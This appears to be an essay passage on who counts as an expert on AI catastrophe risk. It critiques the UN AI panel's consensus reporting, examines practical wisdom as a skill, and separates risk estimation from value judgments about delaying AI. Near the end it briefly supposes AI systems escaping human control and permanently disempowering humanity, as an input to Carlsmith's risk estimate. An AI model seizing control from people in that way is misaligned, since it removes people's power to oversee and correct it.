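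The UN Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to document both consensus and disagreement. Its first report instead presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures disagreements readers need to see. They want the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions when members disagree, and to present the competing views with the evidence for each. This seems right, because recording disagreement would make the report more informative, as recorded dissents do for intelligence estimates.

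### What makes a group more than a list of experts

*Collective Wisdom* explains that a group needs an organisational structure, such as a voting procedure or rules for discussion, to form a joint judgment. List's example of a group that cannot form one is a crowd of people who happen to be in Leicester Square at the same time. The crowd would have no joint view even if everyone in it were a professor.

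Structure alone doesn't give a group expertise, since a committee of astrologers can have structure too. The physics team also divided the work usefully, and its members checked one another. A few people who knew the data best drafted the paper, then the rest of the team corrected it and met to argue about the analysis. All three institutions divide the work and review drafts, so they have gone a long way towards group expertise on the parts of their subjects.

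The two AI groups lack someone responsible for the connections between the parts. A reviewer who knows cybersecurity can correct a chapter on cyberattacks, but may have no reason to ask whether its assumptions about AI progress match those in the chapter on jobs. The group could assign that work to a named integration specialist and hold that person responsible for it. The philosopher K. Brad Wray observed that research teams usually blame one person when they discover malpractice. *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* (Sprevak, 2022) discusses a paper that uses this observation to object to the idea of group knowledge. Whether or not the objection succeeds, the practice suggests that a group can divide the work and still hold one person responsible for each part, including the connections.

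Even a well-organised group can fail if its members came to the subject in the same way. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel chose its priorities, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. The two AI reports are also less independent than they look, because Bengio leads or co-leads both groups, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the safety report, and the UN panel cites that report. Agreement between the two reports would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

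Politics can distort a group's findings too. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. A government can't easily dismiss a summary it has approved. But governments would be tempted to negotiate a probability of AI catastrophe, because a higher figure would strengthen the case for restricting particular countries' companies.

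The remaining danger is that a group will make only weak statements that nearly all its members can accept. Suppose a 40-member panel could state only what every member accepted. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given true statement, the panel could make that statement only 13% of the time. The UN panel does not require unanimity, but any group that wants broad agreement has a similar incentive to choose weak statements. "Experts disagree about the likelihood" is true, but a member who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can sign it as easily as one who puts it at 50%. A panel can avoid this by publishing each member's probability for each premise, with reasons, alongside its joint estimate. Readers could then see how much the members agree, although they still couldn't check whether the joint estimate was right.

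## Practical wisdom as expertise in weighing everything

A government that receives a panel's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe still has to decide how to respond. Machine-learning research can show that a safeguard fails in tests, and economics can show what a year's delay would cost, but neither shows how much delay the extra safety is worth. Philosophers since Aristotle have thought that such judgments require practical wisdom, or phronesis, the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations. A practically wise person would know which considerations are relevant and how much weight each deserves, so they might seem to be the right expert for a composite question.

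### Wisdom, theory and craft

Aristotle's wise person thinks well about the good life in general, not just about one part of it, such as health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes his contrast with thinkers such as Thales, who knew admirable and difficult things but not what was good for them. Practical wisdom therefore differs from theoretical knowledge, and Aristotle also distinguished it from technical skill. A boatbuilder knows how to make a good boat, but that skill isn't enough to decide whether the town should spend its money on boats or on a hospital.

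Good intentions are not enough either. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, the philosopher Matt Stichter discusses an example from Rosalind Hursthouse in which two people want to save a child from drowning in a fast river. One jumps straight in and can't keep up with the current. The wiser one runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child before jumping in.

### Swartwood's argument that wisdom is a skill

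The philosopher Jason Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as a firefighter's skill in making decisions. Decisions about how to live depend on many factors that affect one another, and carrying them out takes control over one's feelings and habits. Firefighting and military tactics make similar demands. Psychologists who study experts in demanding fields have found much the same abilities in many of them, so Swartwood expects wise people to have these abilities too:

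- Intuition: a chess expert sees a good move at once, because the position resembles earlier ones.
- Deliberation: the expert can also test that move, or work one out when the position is unfamiliar.
- Judgment about when to trust intuition and when to stop and think.
- Self-regulation: a dog trainer notices when fear or tiredness will get in the way, and knows how to manage it.
- Self-cultivation: an expert chooses practice that will improve the other abilities.

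If Swartwood is right, people can become wise through practice, and psychologists already know something about how they should practice. Someone who had to weigh technical, political and ethical advice about AI could train for the job.

### Learning without a clear result

Firefighters learn because they soon find out whether a fire has gone out. Swartwood accepts that people develop reliable intuition only with clear and accurate feedback, and that stockbrokers, for example, don't get enough of it. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that nobody gets such feedback on decisions about what to do, all things considered. Stichter agrees that this is a problem, because living well is such a broad and vague goal that people can't easily tell whether they are getting closer to it.

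Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom*, replies that people can get feedback by testing their principles against particular cases. He gives the example of Gandhi, who had a badly injured calf put to death because it was in agony and beyond help. A neighbour objected that nobody has the right to take life. Gandhi answered that this principle would also forbid using disinfectant, or killing a swordsman who was attacking everyone he met. Most people can't accept those implications, so they have reason to look for a better principle. Swartwood adds that teachers and doctors often learn from results that are late and unclear. Another philosopher, Cheng-hung Tsai, points out that living well can be broken down into smaller goals that are easier to get feedback on.

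These replies work fairly well for everyday life, where people can find out whether an honest conversation helped a friend. But testing principles against cases mainly shows whether someone's judgments are consistent. A firefighter with a mistaken belief can see that the fire is still burning, whereas a bad principle may fit all of a person's judgments if the same prejudice shapes them all. People also get little practice at decisions about AI catastrophe, because nobody has made dozens of decisions about technology that could end humanity and seen how each turned out.

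### Whether a skill can choose its own goals

Another objection comes from Aristotle's distinction between wisdom and craft. A boatbuilder starts with the goal of making a good boat, but a wise person also has to work out which goals are worth having. Swartwood replies that firefighters do something similar when they choose between protecting their crew, saving residents and limiting damage to property.

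Stichter doesn't think this is enough. Those goals are still fixed, even if there are several, and a firefighter can be excellent without ever asking whether they are worthwhile. Someone can likewise become an expert in deceptive advertising, but a wise person would see that they shouldn't do it. A tennis player who misses a match to help the victims of a car crash chooses wisely, but that doesn't make her better at tennis.

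Stichter believes that virtues such as kindness and courage are skills, but he regards the wisdom that guides them as a body of knowledge about what matters in life. People gain this knowledge in more than one way, including through experience. He draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argues that knowing the value of one thing requires knowing its value relative to others. For example, people who understand the value of money know when to give it up for someone's safety.

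In his later paper, Swartwood answers that some skills include choosing goals. Good teachers, for example, have to decide whether to raise test scores or develop their students' character. He also argues that wisdom could involve the five abilities even if only wisdom required people to choose their goals. This seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that wisdom is a skill like firefighting. Neither Swartwood's abilities nor Stichter's knowledge of what matters would enable anyone to work out how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

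### How psychologists measure wise reasoning

The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies wise reasoning, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering how a situation might change, seeing it from other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise. Justin Brienza, Grossmann and others developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which asks people how they thought about a particular situation instead of how wise they are in general. *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* reports results from 4,463 people. Scores were reliable and appeared independent of several biases, such as people's tendency to present themselves in a good light.

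People's scores were only moderately stable. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.48 between scores on the test taken two years apart. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scored in the top half the first time has about a two-in-three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two by luck. Correlations with other measures of wisdom were lower, between 0.19 and 0.39, so different tests would often identify different people as wise.

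Some of this instability is probably real. In *Wisdom in Context*, Grossmann reports that people's ability to think wisely varies dramatically between situations. They do worse when they focus on themselves, and taking a more detached view of their own problems helps. Whether people are alone or with friends can also make a difference, according to the University of Waterloo's *Study finds that our level of wisdom varies depending on the situation*, although Grossmann says there that personality matters too. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* notes that people often named as wise, such as Einstein and Martin Luther King, showed more wisdom in their work than in their private lives.

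Calling anyone wise in general is therefore risky. An AI researcher might reason wisely about another company's dilemma but badly about whether to delay a product that would make them rich. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian Miller goes further and takes seriously the idea that practical wisdom doesn't exist as a trait, though his reasons are mainly conceptual. The evidence on variation doesn't require this conclusion, since a person can be wiser than most people on average and still sometimes reason badly.

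*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* summarises evidence that wise reasoning is partly distinct from intelligence and personality. But measures of wisdom don't always predict how well people's lives go. *Looking Beyond Linear* reports no correlation between people's well-being and an interview-based measure of their wisdom about their own lives. Neither finding shows that people who score high on these measures are better at estimating the probability of a disaster.

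In *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?*, Swartwood doubts that such tests measure practical wisdom at all. Researchers can check whether a test identifies good chess players because they know who wins games. In teaching, a good practice in one classroom can be a mistake in another, and when trained raters scored videos of teachers on good practices, such as giving useful feedback, the scores didn't reliably predict how much students learned.

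Tests of wisdom have the same weakness. In one, participants say what a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry immediately should consider. A highly rated answer is that marriage is usually a bad idea at that age, but that she might be terminally ill or belong to another culture. Swartwood points out that a clever student of anthropology could give this answer without knowing what the girl should do.

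### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation would probably end years of pain but has a 5% chance of killing them. The surgeon is better able to estimate that chance, while the patient is better able to judge whether the relief is worth the risk, and a wise friend could help with that judgment. Dreading the operation gives neither the patient nor the friend a reason to change the 5% estimate.

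The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a one-year delay would halve the probability of catastrophe. If the probability is 1%, the delay lowers it by half a percentage point. On a simple comparison of expected harms, it is worthwhile to delay if a catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. If the probability is 20%, the delay lowers it by ten points, and a catastrophe would only have to be more than ten times as bad.

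Two officials who put the probability at 1% and 20% will therefore both support the delay if they think a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse. But officials who agree on 1% will disagree about the delay if one thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse and the other only a hundred times.

No forecasting record shows which multiple is right. It depends on how much future generations matter, and on what is owed to people who will die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured. The officials must also ask whether it is fair to expose people to a risk they never accepted, and whether multiplying probabilities by harms is a good way to decide. Practical wisdom has a strong claim to be the relevant expertise here, because these are questions about what people ought to do when important things conflict.

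Practical wisdom has a much weaker claim to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Humility and attention to other perspectives probably help forecasters, as they seem to have helped Tetlock's foxes. But they can't replace evidence, so a wise person who knew nothing about AI would do best to say so.

Mixing the two tasks can also cause mistakes. Suppose an adviser thinks the probability of catastrophe is 2% but reports 10% because the outcome would be so terrible. If a government then multiplies 10% by the harm, it counts the harm twice and gives the risk five times the weight it should have.

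The tasks are not completely separate, since someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability. But once that is decided, people's values should not change the estimate.

### The ethical part of Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so his overall probability depends partly on an ethical judgment. Suppose someone thinks that AI systems that had taken control would be equally likely to leave a lifeless world or to run a thriving one, in which people live comfortably but never regain power. The lifeless world is clearly a catastrophe. If the permanent loss of power makes the thriving world a catastrophe too, the sixth premise has a probability of 100%, and otherwise it has a probability of 50%. Multiplying each by Carlsmith's figures for the first five premises gives a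 total probability of catastrophe of 5.4% or 2.7%.

Swartwood's method of testing principles could help people decide whether losing power is a catastrophe in itself. Someone who says that losing power is bad only if it makes people less comfortable could consider a country whose foreign rulers keep everyone healthy and entertained but never allow an election. If that seems seriously wrong, the principle needs revising. People testing a principle should also consider who benefits from the answer. Stichter cites the philosopher Nancy Snow's argument that false beliefs about what was good for women and enslaved people often served those who held power over them. People who expect to profit from advanced AI might similarly find it too easy to believe that others would be content without power.

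Even here, practical wisdom has limits. Aristotle thought that it takes long experience of life, and nobody has experience of a world that machines control. The value of such a world also depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious, and being good at everyday decisions isn't enough to answer that. A moral philosopher or a consciousness researcher may be more help than someone who gives friends good advice.

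### Checking a claim to be wise

*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* mentions the worry that even if moral experts exist, ordinary people might not be able to identify them. Swartwood illustrates a related difficulty with an imaginary game called Mess, which uses chess pieces but has no clear rule for winning. Players agree that some strategies are better than others, but not on which ones. Nobody could devise a reliable test of who plays Mess well. A player might still improve by thinking carefully about past games, so people might likewise become wiser even though nobody else can score their progress.

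Outsiders can find signs that someone lacks wisdom more easily than signs that someone has it. Knowing how the pieces move doesn't make someone a chess expert, but not knowing rules it out. Similarly, an adviser who never admits ignorance, can't state the other side's case or ignores the people a decision would harm is probably not wise. Socrates questioned the craftsmen of Athens and found that they knew their crafts but also claimed to know about things far outside those crafts. Anyone can check whether a modern expert does the same, as when an engineer gives confident opinions about treaties.

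People can also ask for reasons. An expert firefighter may act well without being able to say why, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that wise people are supposed to be able to advise others. An adviser on AI could state the probability they are using, its source, what they think is at stake and why they recommend a delay. Specialists could then check the probability, and members of the public could test the values against cases of their own. They might find the reasons convincing even if they could not have thought of them, without first having to decide whether the adviser is wise.
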